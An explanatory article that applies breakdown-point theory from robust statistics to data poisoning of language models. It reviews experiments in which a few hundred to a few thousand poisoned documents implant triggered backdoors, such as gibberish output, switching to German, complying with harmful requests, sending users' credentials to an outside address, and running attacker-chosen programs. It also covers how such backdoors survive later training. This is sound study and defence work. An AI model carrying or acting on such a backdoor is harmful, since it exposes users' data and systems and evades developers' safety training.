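# What breakdown-point theory predicts about how little poisoned data implants a behaviour in a language model

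## What is a breakdown point, and what is data poisoning?

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the examples a machine-learning system learns from. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from a huge amount of text, much of which its makers collect automatically from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore try to get it into that text. How much poisoned text does it take to change what the model does?

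Statisticians have worked on a general form of this question since the 1960s. Their field, robust statistics, studies how far bad data can distort an estimate and looks for estimates that bad data distort less. Its best-known measure of an estimate's resistance to bad data, the breakdown point, is a fraction of the data. In experiments on language models, however, implanting a simple behaviour took a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, about 250, regardless of the amount of clean text.

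### Eleven thermometers

Suppose that eleven thermometers hang in one room and read, in degrees Celsius,

17, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 22, 24.

The mean and the median, which is the sixth reading in order of size, are both 20. If a clerk leaves out a decimal point and records the last reading as 2,400, the mean jumps to 236. The median stays at 20 because the false reading still counts as just one reading above the middle. Someone acting on purpose could set the mean to any value M. The other ten readings add up to 196, so they would replace the 24 with 11M − 196. For a mean of 1,000, the false reading is 10,804.

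The median is harder to move. To push it up with k replacements, an attacker does best to replace the k lowest readings with very large ones.

| Readings replaced | Highest mean the attacker can reach | Highest median the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | no limit | 20 |
| 2 | no limit | 21 |
| 3 | no limit | 22 |
| 4 | no limit | 22 |
| 5 | no limit | 24 |
| 6 | no limit | no limit |

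After five replacements, six genuine readings remain, and the median is the largest of them. This is a poor estimate, but a working thermometer did record it. After the sixth replacement, the median is itself a false reading, and the attacker can set it to any value.

David Donoho and Peter Huber turned this into a definition in 1983. For an estimator T and a sample x of n points, the finite-sample breakdown point is

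(1/n) · min{ k : sup |T(x) − T(x′)| = ∞ },

where x′ runs over every sample that keeps at least n − k of the original points. It is, in words, the smallest share of the data whose replacement can make the answer arbitrarily wrong. For the mean it is 1/n. For the median, as Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, record, it is (n+1)/2 rounded down to a whole number and then divided by n, which gives 6/11 for the thermometers and comes ever closer to 1/2 as the sample grows.

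An attacker may also add points and leave the honest data alone. The breakdown point is then k/(N + k), where N is the number of honest points and k is the smallest number of additions that does the damage. It is 1/(N + 1) for the mean and 1/2 for the median, so it takes eleven false thermometers to break the median of eleven honest ones. *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points* (Serfling, 2009) proves that if either the addition or the replacement version converges to a limit as the sample grows, the other converges to the same limit. This is useful for studying poisoned text, where attackers mostly add documents. If m documents in a corpus of N are poisoned, m is the poison count and ε = m/N is the contamination fraction, and for large N it hardly matters whether the m documents replaced others or were added to them.

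A second, more confusing difference is that some authors record the largest share of bad data that an estimator withstands, while Donoho and Huber record the smallest share that ruins it. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) uses the first convention, so it lists a breakdown point of 0 for the mean and 5/11 for the median of eleven numbers, although the estimators behave the same under either convention.

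### Why half is the ceiling

No translation-equivariant estimator has a higher breakdown point than the median. An estimator is translation equivariant if adding the same amount to every reading raises the estimate by that amount. For example, converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin adds 273.15 to every reading, so the median also rises by 273.15.

A sample from Davies and Gather's *Breakdown and Groups* (2005) shows why an estimator can't withstand corruption of half its data if adding the same amount to every value shifts its estimate by that amount. The sample consists of 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, followed by the same three numbers with a large amount λ added to each. Suppose that corrupting half the data could never move the estimate by more than some distance M. The six true values may all have been near 1.5, with an attacker raising three of them by λ. If the estimate from those true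 values is t, the estimate from the corrupted sample must lie within M of t. But the true values may instead have all been near 1.5 + λ, with an attacker lowering three of them by λ. The estimate from the true values would then be t + λ, and the estimate from the corrupted sample would have to lie within M of that. The corrupted sample is the same in both cases, so the estimator must give the same answer, but if λ is 3M, no answer lies within M of both t and t + λ. A set of MIT course notes, *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), gives the same argument for a sample of any size.

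Without the requirement about shifts, the ceiling no longer applies. An estimator that ignores the thermometers and always returns 20 has a breakdown point of 1, but it is useless. Prior knowledge can give a more sensible estimator the same breakdown point. If we know the room is between 0 and 40 degrees, we can limit any estimate to that range, and no amount of bad data will send it to infinity. Davies and Gather make this point to show how much the classical theory depends on equivariance.

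The classical definition of breakdown, in which bad data can drive an estimate to infinity, is hard to apply to language models. A model's behaviour is described by probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, so under a literal reading no amount of bad text could cause breakdown. Log-odds can go to infinity, but if we measured distance that way, breakdown would require absolute certainty, and an implanted behaviour that appeared nine times out of ten would not count.

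*The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) proposes a variant that fits better, the smallest share of the data that can move a statistic by at least a stated amount η. As η grows without limit, this share becomes the classical breakdown point. For the thermometers, moving the median by 2 degrees takes 3/11 of the readings and moving it by 4 degrees takes 5/11, while for the mean 1/11 is enough at every η. The paper also defines the inverse, the largest shift that m altered points can cause. Someone must now choose η, however, and Davies and Gather had warned that the definition would lose its simplicity if a large number replaced infinity. Frank Hampel, who introduced the term "breakdown point" in his 1968 thesis, was less concerned. In his *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), he described the breakdown point as a flexible tool and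 wrote that "different needs require different definitions".

Even the classical breakdown point can depend on the data as well as on the estimator. The median absolute deviation, which measures spread as the median distance of the readings from their own median, usually has a breakdown point near 1/2. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven numbers, five of them equal to 1.3, for which it is 1/11. Changing one more number to 1.3 makes six of the eleven equal, so the estimated spread falls to zero, which counts as breakdown for a measure of spread.

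### What the adversary may do

The attacker in the table knew which readings were lowest. A weaker attacker would not, and theorists use different models of contamination to capture such differences. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes three models that recur throughout the literature. In each, P is the distribution of honest data and ε is the contamination fraction.

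In Huber's mixture model, the data come from (1−ε)P + εQ. Each point comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1−ε, and otherwise from a distribution Q that the adversary chooses. The adversary chooses Q without seeing the honest sample and cannot remove honest points. The number of bad points is random, about εn in a sample of n.

Under total variation contamination, the adversary may replace P with any distribution within total variation distance ε of it, and so can remove honest data from one region as well as add false data to another. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Every Huber mixture is within distance ε of P, but many distributions within that distance are not Huber mixtures. The adversary must still choose the distribution before the sample is drawn.

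The strong contamination model drops that last restriction. The adversary sees all n honest points before replacing up to εn of them with any values it chooses. The attacker in the thermometer table works this way. It can move the mean arbitrarily far by replacing a single point, so εn ≥ 1 is enough.

Suppose the honest data in Huber's model follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The worst Q puts all its weight far out on one side, and the median of the mixture is the b that solves (1−ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ(b) is the probability that an honest value falls below b. Loh derives this formula and shows that no shift-respecting estimator has a smaller worst-case bias. The median moves by about 0.013 standard deviations with 1% contamination, 0.14 with 10%, and 0.97 with 40%, and the shift grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

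The formula does not include the sample size, so collecting ten times as much data from the same contaminated source does not reduce the error. Diakonikolas and Kane note that in general no estimator's error shrinks to zero under contamination. If the number of bad points stays fixed while the number of honest points grows, ε falls and so does the damage. People ordinarily expect dilution to work this way, so it was surprising that a constant number of poisoned documents could implant a behaviour however large the training set.

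A stranger who poisons a web corpus by publishing pages closely resembles Huber's adversary, because they can add text but cannot delete other people's. The match is imperfect because they can read much of the web before writing. An insider with permission to edit the dataset has the powers of the adversary in the strong model.

### Influence

The breakdown point describes catastrophe. For small disturbances Hampel devised another instrument, the influence function, which Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Mix into P a tiny proportion t of data all sitting at the point x, see how far the estimate moves, and divide by t:

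IF(x) = lim (t→0) [ T((1−t)P + tδₓ) − T(P) ] / t,

where δₓ is the distribution with all its weight at x. For the mean this comes to x minus the mean of P, which grows without limit as x moves away. For the median it is +1/(2p) when x lies above the median and −1/(2p) when x lies below, where p is the density of P at the median. With the normal distribution used above, that is about 1.25 in either direction. A reading of 2,400 therefore pulls on the median exactly as hard as a reading of 25. An estimator has bounded influence if some finite number caps the pull of every possible x.

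Bounded influence and a high breakdown point often go together, but they are separate properties. The trimmed mean, for example, discards the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the data and averages the rest. No single point can move it far, yet its breakdown point is only 5%, because an attacker with a larger share can place more false readings at one end than the trimming removes. Huber, as cited by Loh, compared an estimator to a bridge. The influence function gives the effect of an infinitesimal load, and the breakdown point gives the load the bridge can carry before it falls. Hampel wanted the breakdown point as a warning of how far one could trust the influence function, which is a derivative. His rule of thumb was that linear extrapolation from the influence function is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and remains usable a little past half of it.

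Language models are trained by minimising a sum of losses, and a large family of statistical estimators, the M-estimators, is defined in a similar way. An M-estimator is the value T that minimises Σρ(xᵢ − T), where ρ is the loss and the xᵢ are the data points. If ρ squares its argument, the result is the mean, and if ρ takes the absolute value, it is the median. The slope of ρ determines how strongly each point pulls on the estimate. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) showed that the breakdown point is 1/2 when ρ is symmetric and its slope never decreases and never exceeds a fixed bound. The choice of loss therefore determines whether a single point can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

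### Training a model and poisoning it

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the long first phase of its making, the model's developers adjust θ so that the tokens that really came next receive high probability. The loss on a document x, written ℓ(θ; x), is the average over its tokens of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave them. Counting each document equally, pretraining looks for parameters that make

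L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ)

small over the N documents of the corpus. Nobody can solve this directly, so the training program proceeds in steps. It takes a batch of B documents and computes for each one the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss on that document rises fastest. It averages the B gradients, moves θ a short way in the opposite direction, and takes the next batch.

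Each training step therefore relies on a mean, which a single bad point can move arbitrarily far. But one poisoned document does not wreck a model, because its author chooses words and has no direct control over the gradient, whereas the thermometer attacker could write down 10,804 as a reading. At the network's output, the slope of the loss on a token with respect to each candidate token's score is the probability the model gave that candidate, minus 1 if it was the token that came next, so the slope always lies between −1 and 1. Developers also commonly cap the length of the averaged gradient. Once the model predicts the poisoned text well, the gradient from that text is close to zero.

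Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe the general poisoning problem as two minimisations, one inside the other. The developer solves the inner one by fitting the model's parameters θ to the clean and poisoned data together. The attacker solves the outer one by choosing the poisoned data, within whatever limits apply, so that the fitted model gives the output the attacker wants. These limits differ from classical robust statistics, where a bad point may take any value.

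Goldblum and colleagues call an attack untargeted when it aims to make a model worse across a wide range of inputs, for example by making a spam filter reject legitimate mail. A targeted attack aims to change the model's behaviour on particular inputs without affecting the rest. One of their examples makes a speech recognition system mishear one person saying one digit.

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger, some phrase or feature of the input, is present. Somebody has to supply the trigger after training, so the survey classes backdoors as attacks on both training and use. Experimenters measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the implanted behaviour appears. If a model misbehaves on 180 of 200 prompts that contain the trigger, the rate is 90%. This figure means little without the rate on the same prompts with the trigger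 removed. If the implanted behaviour is producing gibberish, for example, a model that answers every prompt with gibberish would score 100% without having a backdoor.

Untargeted attacks resemble the thermometer example because the attacker tries to move an overall quantity away from its proper value. A backdoor instead changes how the model behaves on inputs that contain a trigger, and can leave its average error almost unchanged. If the trigger appears in one ordinary input in a million, a model that fails on every triggered input and no others has an error rate of one in a million in ordinary use. Its attack success rate, however, may have risen from near 0 to near 1.

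That quantity has natural thresholds, so the approach of Ke and Avella Medina carries over. We can fix a success rate, say 90%, and look for the smallest poison count m that reaches it. But a breakdown point is a minimum over every attack that the rules allow, and an experimenter tries only one or a few kinds of poisoned document. If 250 documents of one kind are enough, the true minimum is 250 or lower, and the experiment does not show how much lower.

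## How many poisoned documents did it take in the experiments?

Until late 2025, researchers who poisoned language models usually reported the amount of poisoned data as a percentage. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) attacked reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage at which developers teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. In RLHF, people compare pairs of the chatbot's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who adds a trigger word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. When 0.5% of the comparisons came from this annotator, the reward model's accuracy on triggered requests fell from 75%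 to 44%. Implanting the backdoor in the chatbot itself took about 5%.

In Rando and Tramèr's dataset, 0.5% was 212 comparisons and 5% was roughly 2,100. They kept the dataset the same size throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether implanting the behaviour takes a certain number of poisoned comparisons or a certain percentage.

The first large test on pretraining has the same ambiguity. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, and poisoned 0.1% of each model's training tokens. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. The fourth,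 a backdoor meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, did not. For the most potent attack, which makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger, they also tried smaller amounts of poison and found a clear effect at 0.001% of the tokens and above. But every model was trained on the same number of tokens, 100 billion, so a given percentage always meant the same amount of poison.

### Seventy-two pretraining runs

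Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data. The project was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The distinction matters in practice because developers train larger models on more text. If an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of that text, the attack would become less practical as models grew. At 0.1%, poisoning the largest model in the study would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length the team used.

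The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 study of how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more data. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus, regardless of its size. To vary the clean data without changing the model, the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount. This made eight combinations of model and corpus, or 24 set-ups with the three poison counts. The team ran each set-up with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

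The backdoor was the gibberish attack from Zhang and colleagues. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Researchers can measure this behaviour right after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up only after the model has learned to follow instructions.

To test a model, the team had it continue 300 passages that it had not seen in training, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so text in which every token has a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text had noticeably degraded. This measure is an average over prompts, not an attack success rate. The cutoff of 50 corresponds to η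 in Ke and Avella Medina's threshold breakdown point, which has to be chosen.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, with perplexity rising by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The table gives these shares as poisoned tokens per million, calculated from the average document length of 1,680 tokens.

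| Parameters | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed), per million | 250 documents (succeeded), per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 28 | 70 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 7 | 17.5 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 8.4 | 21 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.2 | 3.0 |
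| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.65 | 1.6 |

No threshold expressed as a fraction can fit these results, because a dose of 28 per million failed in the smallest corpus and a dose of 1.6 per million succeeded in the largest. Larger models being easier to poison cannot be the whole explanation, since the pattern also holds within a single model size. For the 2-billion-parameter model, 8.4 per million failed and 5.3 per million succeeded. For the 600-million-parameter model, 28 per million failed and 17.5 per million succeeded.

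In the plots that Anthropic published with its summary of the work, the curves for the four model sizes nearly coincide at 500 poisoned documents, with a final rise in perplexity of between about 355 and 460. At 250 documents the curves differ more. The smallest model's perplexity rose last and least, ending about 240 higher, while the others ended at least 400 higher. Dilution would produce the reverse, since the smallest model had the highest concentration of poison. The plots also show that perplexity began to climb in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The 2-billion-parameter model took 100 to 200, and the smallest 150 to 250, whether its corpus was half, equal to or double the usual size.

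The experiment leaves open whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens. All the poisoned documents were generated the same way and had similar lengths, so the amount needed could be either 250 documents or 420,000 tokens. The difference matters to an attacker because, as Anthropic points out, someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

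The figure of 250 counts the documents that must reach the training data, not the pages an attacker would have to publish. A crawler has to find each page, and the developer's filters have to let it through. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, developed a method for estimating how much planted text reaches the training data, and found that public comment sections are a feasible route.

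The experiments were also limited in scale. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and no model was trained on more than 40 tokens per parameter. Developers often train on many more tokens per parameter. Zhang and colleagues based their models on OLMo, an open language model, and described their 100 billion tokens as about 5% of its full training run. That implies a full run of about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter version.

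### German on command, and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tested a second one, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save computing power, they resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers had released snapshots taken during its training. They could measure the attack success rate directly by checking whether the language changed. Starting from the halfway snapshot, they varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, however much clean text came between those examples.

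They also took three snapshots, already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. All three reached a high success rate after about four batches, even though the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first. Four batches, however, contain about 4,000 examples, far more than 250. Part of the reason is that poison works less efficiently when many examples share a batch, but the result is still a reason not to treat 250 as a universal constant.

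Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They taught Llama to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed the request. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the total. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger and refused all those without it.

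The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and each had three parts: harmless requests with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer. The second and third parts were always equal in size, so poison made up half of the harmful requests in every dataset. Only the harmless part grew independently, and none of the added examples contradicted the backdoor. The result therefore shows that unrelated data do not dilute a backdoor. The finding would be much stronger if the extra 99,000 examples had shown the model refusing harmful requests, especially requests that contained the trigger.

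The same goes for the GPT-3.5-turbo runs on switching to German, where the clean data were English questions with English answers and no trigger. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weaker for the largest dataset, where most of the data points come from a single run. On the harmful-request task, GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. The team could not establish why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model. In their other tests, though, the learning rate (the size of each training step) strongly affected the number required.

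The title of the paper says "near-constant", and the "near" is needed. The team fitted curves to the fine-tuning results, and in those curves the required number of poisoned documents rises with the size of the dataset, but so slowly that a hundredfold increase in size barely changes it.

### How long the backdoors lasted

Developers keep training a model after the last poisoned document. When Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack's success rate fell slowly. The speed of the fall depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they chose not to propose a rule because they had only three mixtures to compare. Poisoning had also made the models somewhat prone to react to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. The clean training removed this tendency but left much of the backdoor in place, which would help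 the attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice.

Llama lost its backdoor more thoroughly. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero after 100,000 further clean examples.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for the training that makes a chatbot safe, the team wrote examples in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned the backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples, 50 to 100 of these corrections greatly weakened it, and 100 or more brought its success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 corrections brought the success rate almost to zero. The corrections did not contain the trigger, so a developer could use this method without knowing it. But the team knew that the behaviour to suppress was answering in German,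 which a developer who only suspects poisoning in general would not know.

This may explain why Zhang and colleagues found that some backdoors survived chat training and others did not. Their safety training consisted of examples of good responses to harmful requests, and the backdoor that made models comply with such requests disappeared. Nothing in ordinary chat data addresses a model that produces gibberish after a strange string of characters, and that backdoor persisted, in some models on nearly every triggered prompt. This explanation is incomplete, because Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors that researchers had fine-tuned into a larger model withstood safety training directed at them.

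Souly and colleagues did not put any of their models through realistic post-training, the steps that turn a pretrained model into a product, and they list this as a gap. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) partly fills this gap. The researchers started with models that showed the backdoor on every triggered test after fine-tuning on 2,500 poisoned and 2,500 clean records of software agents at work. They then gave the models ordinary training, with no correction aimed at the backdoor. Training on 5,000 clean records of solved programming tasks lowered the backdoor's success rate to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. A further 150 steps of reinforcement learning did not reduce the rate, which ended at 44% and 55%.

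### Behaviours that needed more

The clearest evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour comes from fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. A backdoored agent does what the user asks, but when the system date is in 2026 it also sends the user's credentials to an outside address. The researchers built each poisoned example from an ordinary conversation by changing the year and adding one command. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times, each time with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model issued the extra command on at least 90% of triggered requests.

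No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, even where poison made up 49% of the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the count matters and the share does not. As evidence they group the runs by share:

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs | Runs in which the backdoor installed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 |
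| 25–35% | 48 | 22 |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 |

The installation rate rises overall with the poisoned share, from none of the runs to all of them. It dips once, between 25–35% and 35–45%, which is why they say that grouping by share gives no steady trend. The overall rise is expected in this design whether the count or the share matters, because runs with more poison usually had a higher share of it too. The benign data varied only fourfold, against a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. The firm result is that every run with a poison count below 750 failed, even when the share was high. The evidence that extra benign data would never raise the required count is weaker.

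Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs used the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples and differed only in their random seed, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have told the runs apart by watching the loss.

The one strong effect of the benign examples was to teach the model when to leave the command out. Of the 36 installed models with at least as many benign as poisoned examples, 31 issued the command on no more than 2% of untriggered requests, but only 7 of the other 27 did so. With 795 benign examples, the median installed model had learned the behaviour without the condition, and sent the credentials on 94% of untriggered requests.

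At the other extreme, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that 23 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 90% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer were enough in one with 7 billion. The experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Pallakonda and colleagues also used LoRA, so the fine-tuning method alone does not explain the gap between 15 examples and 1,000.

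Larger models are not reliably easier to poison either. In *ToxScreen* (2026), which covers models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, a backdoor that causes wrong classifications worked well at most sizes, including 70 billion, but had a success rate of only 2% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. A backdoor that changes the sentiment of the model's answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion.

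*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the most demanding test so far of a small number of poisoned documents in pretraining. Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then used SFT, DPO and finally reinforcement learning to turn them into agents that operate a computer's command line. Only the pretraining data contained poison. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name. They gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command, which is a generous standard. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a success at the end of training. A dash means they report no such run.

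| Parameters | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | rare string | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | rare string | 0.0 | – | 20.8 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | rare string | – | 1.4 | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| 0.6 billion | file path | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 13.1 |
| 1.7 billion | file path | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 51.9 |
| 4 billion | file path | 0.0 | – | – | 92.7 |

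None of the five runs with 250 poisoned documents implanted the behaviour. By contrast, at a dose of 0.1%, the success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.7% with the file path, or 51% if each attempt is counted separately. A different style of poisoned text reached only 3.2% with the same dose, trigger and model.

The failures at 250 documents do not necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues used much shorter documents. Their poisoning rates imply about 200 tokens per document, against 1,680 for the gibberish documents. Their 250 documents therefore held only about 50,000 tokens, less than a third of the number at which the gibberish backdoor had failed. Their 2,500 documents are a closer comparison. These held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had been enough for gibberish at every model size, but produced the command on at most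 1.4% of prompts.

It is harder to say whether the remaining failures happened in pretraining or afterwards. A freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the format of an agent's instructions, so even the backdoors that later proved strong were mostly weak at that point and emerged during SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning changed little. With the file path and the 0.1% dose, the backdoor's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

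These runs cannot settle whether the command backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the corpus. Settling that would require testing a dose that works in corpora of different sizes. The only candidate is 50,000 documents, which gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens. Each rate comes from a single run, and results vary with the random seed here too. At the 0.1% dose, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string differed only in seed, and their final success rates ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

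## Do the theorems predict a fixed fraction or a fixed number?

The classical theorems concern estimators, so applying them here means treating training as an estimator, a rule that takes in a corpus and returns parameters. A theorem then gives the amount of bad data needed to move those parameters a given distance, which the gibberish experiment can test. The 13-billion-parameter model had 21.7 times as many parameters (d) and training tokens as the 600-million-parameter model. If 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, how many should the larger ones have needed?

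| Classical result | Assumption about each poisoned example | The count grows as | 2 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded influence | It can move the fit any distance | constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bounded influence | It moves the fit by at most a fixed amount divided by N | N | 830 | 2,900 | 5,400 |
| Outliers hidden in d-dimensional noise | Its gradient is as long as a typical honest one, about σ√d | N/√d | 460 | 850 | 1,160 |
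| Observed by Souly and colleagues | | no growth seen | 101–250 | 101–250 | 101–250 |

All three predictions assume that the backdoor appears once the fit has moved a certain distance, that this distance is the same for every model, and that all poisoned documents are equally effective. They also treat training as a single fit to the whole corpus. The unbounded-influence result directly gives the number of poisoned documents needed. The other two results give only the rate at which that number grows, so the table starts both at 250 documents for a model with 600 million parameters.

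None of the predictions fits the results. The smallest model's threshold is uncertain because no run used between 100 and 250 documents, but the uncertainty is too small to change this conclusion. Even if that threshold were just over 100, the largest model would need about 2,170 documents under bounded influence and about 470 under the √d rule, and 250 were enough. The runs that varied the corpus at a single model size also rule out both, because each rule makes the required number of documents proportional to N when d is fixed.

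The number of poisoned documents needed could still have grown too slowly for the test to detect. If it rose as the fifth root of corpus size, it would have increased only 1.9-fold between the smallest and largest models, too little to detect with doses of 100, 250 and 500 documents. The test also covered only a backdoor that produces gibberish, and the command backdoor of Hu and colleagues needed far more documents.

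### One document or a fixed share

In regression, where a model predicts a number, a single data point can usually have unbounded influence. Stromberg and Ruppert (1989), in *Breakdown in Nonlinear Regression*, proved that least squares has a breakdown point of 1/n for most nonlinear regression functions. They move one observation's recorded value towards infinity until the error from missing that point exceeds the error from missing all the others. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) shows that neural networks trained with least squares or maximum likelihood likewise have a breakdown point of zero in large samples. But someone poisoning a language model has no recorded value to move towards infinity, and even 100 documents were not enough to implant the behaviour.

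For bounded influence, the calculation starts at the clean optimum, where the average gradient on clean text is zero. If poison replaces a share ε of the corpus, a gradient of εg remains, where g is the average gradient on the poisoned text. The parameters move until the curvature of the loss, a matrix H, balances it:

θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −ε H⁻¹g.

Since ε = m/N, the same shift in a corpus 21.7 times as large takes 21.7 times as many documents. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), the formula for this shift requires a smooth loss that curves upwards in every direction at the clean optimum. The prediction in the table also requires that training reaches that optimum and that H and g have the same effect at every model size. For a backdoor, the curvature condition is the doubtful one, because clean text without the trigger does little to determine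 how the model responds to the trigger.

The fraction does matter for perplexity on clean text. Halder and colleagues pretrained models with various shares of poison, larger than those in backdoor studies, and compared them with matched models trained on clean data. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, Cε^a. The smooth theory requires a = 2, because the clean loss is at its minimum and a small shift proportional to ε raises it in proportion to ε². In the runs, a was not a whole number. It drifted during training and was higher in larger models.

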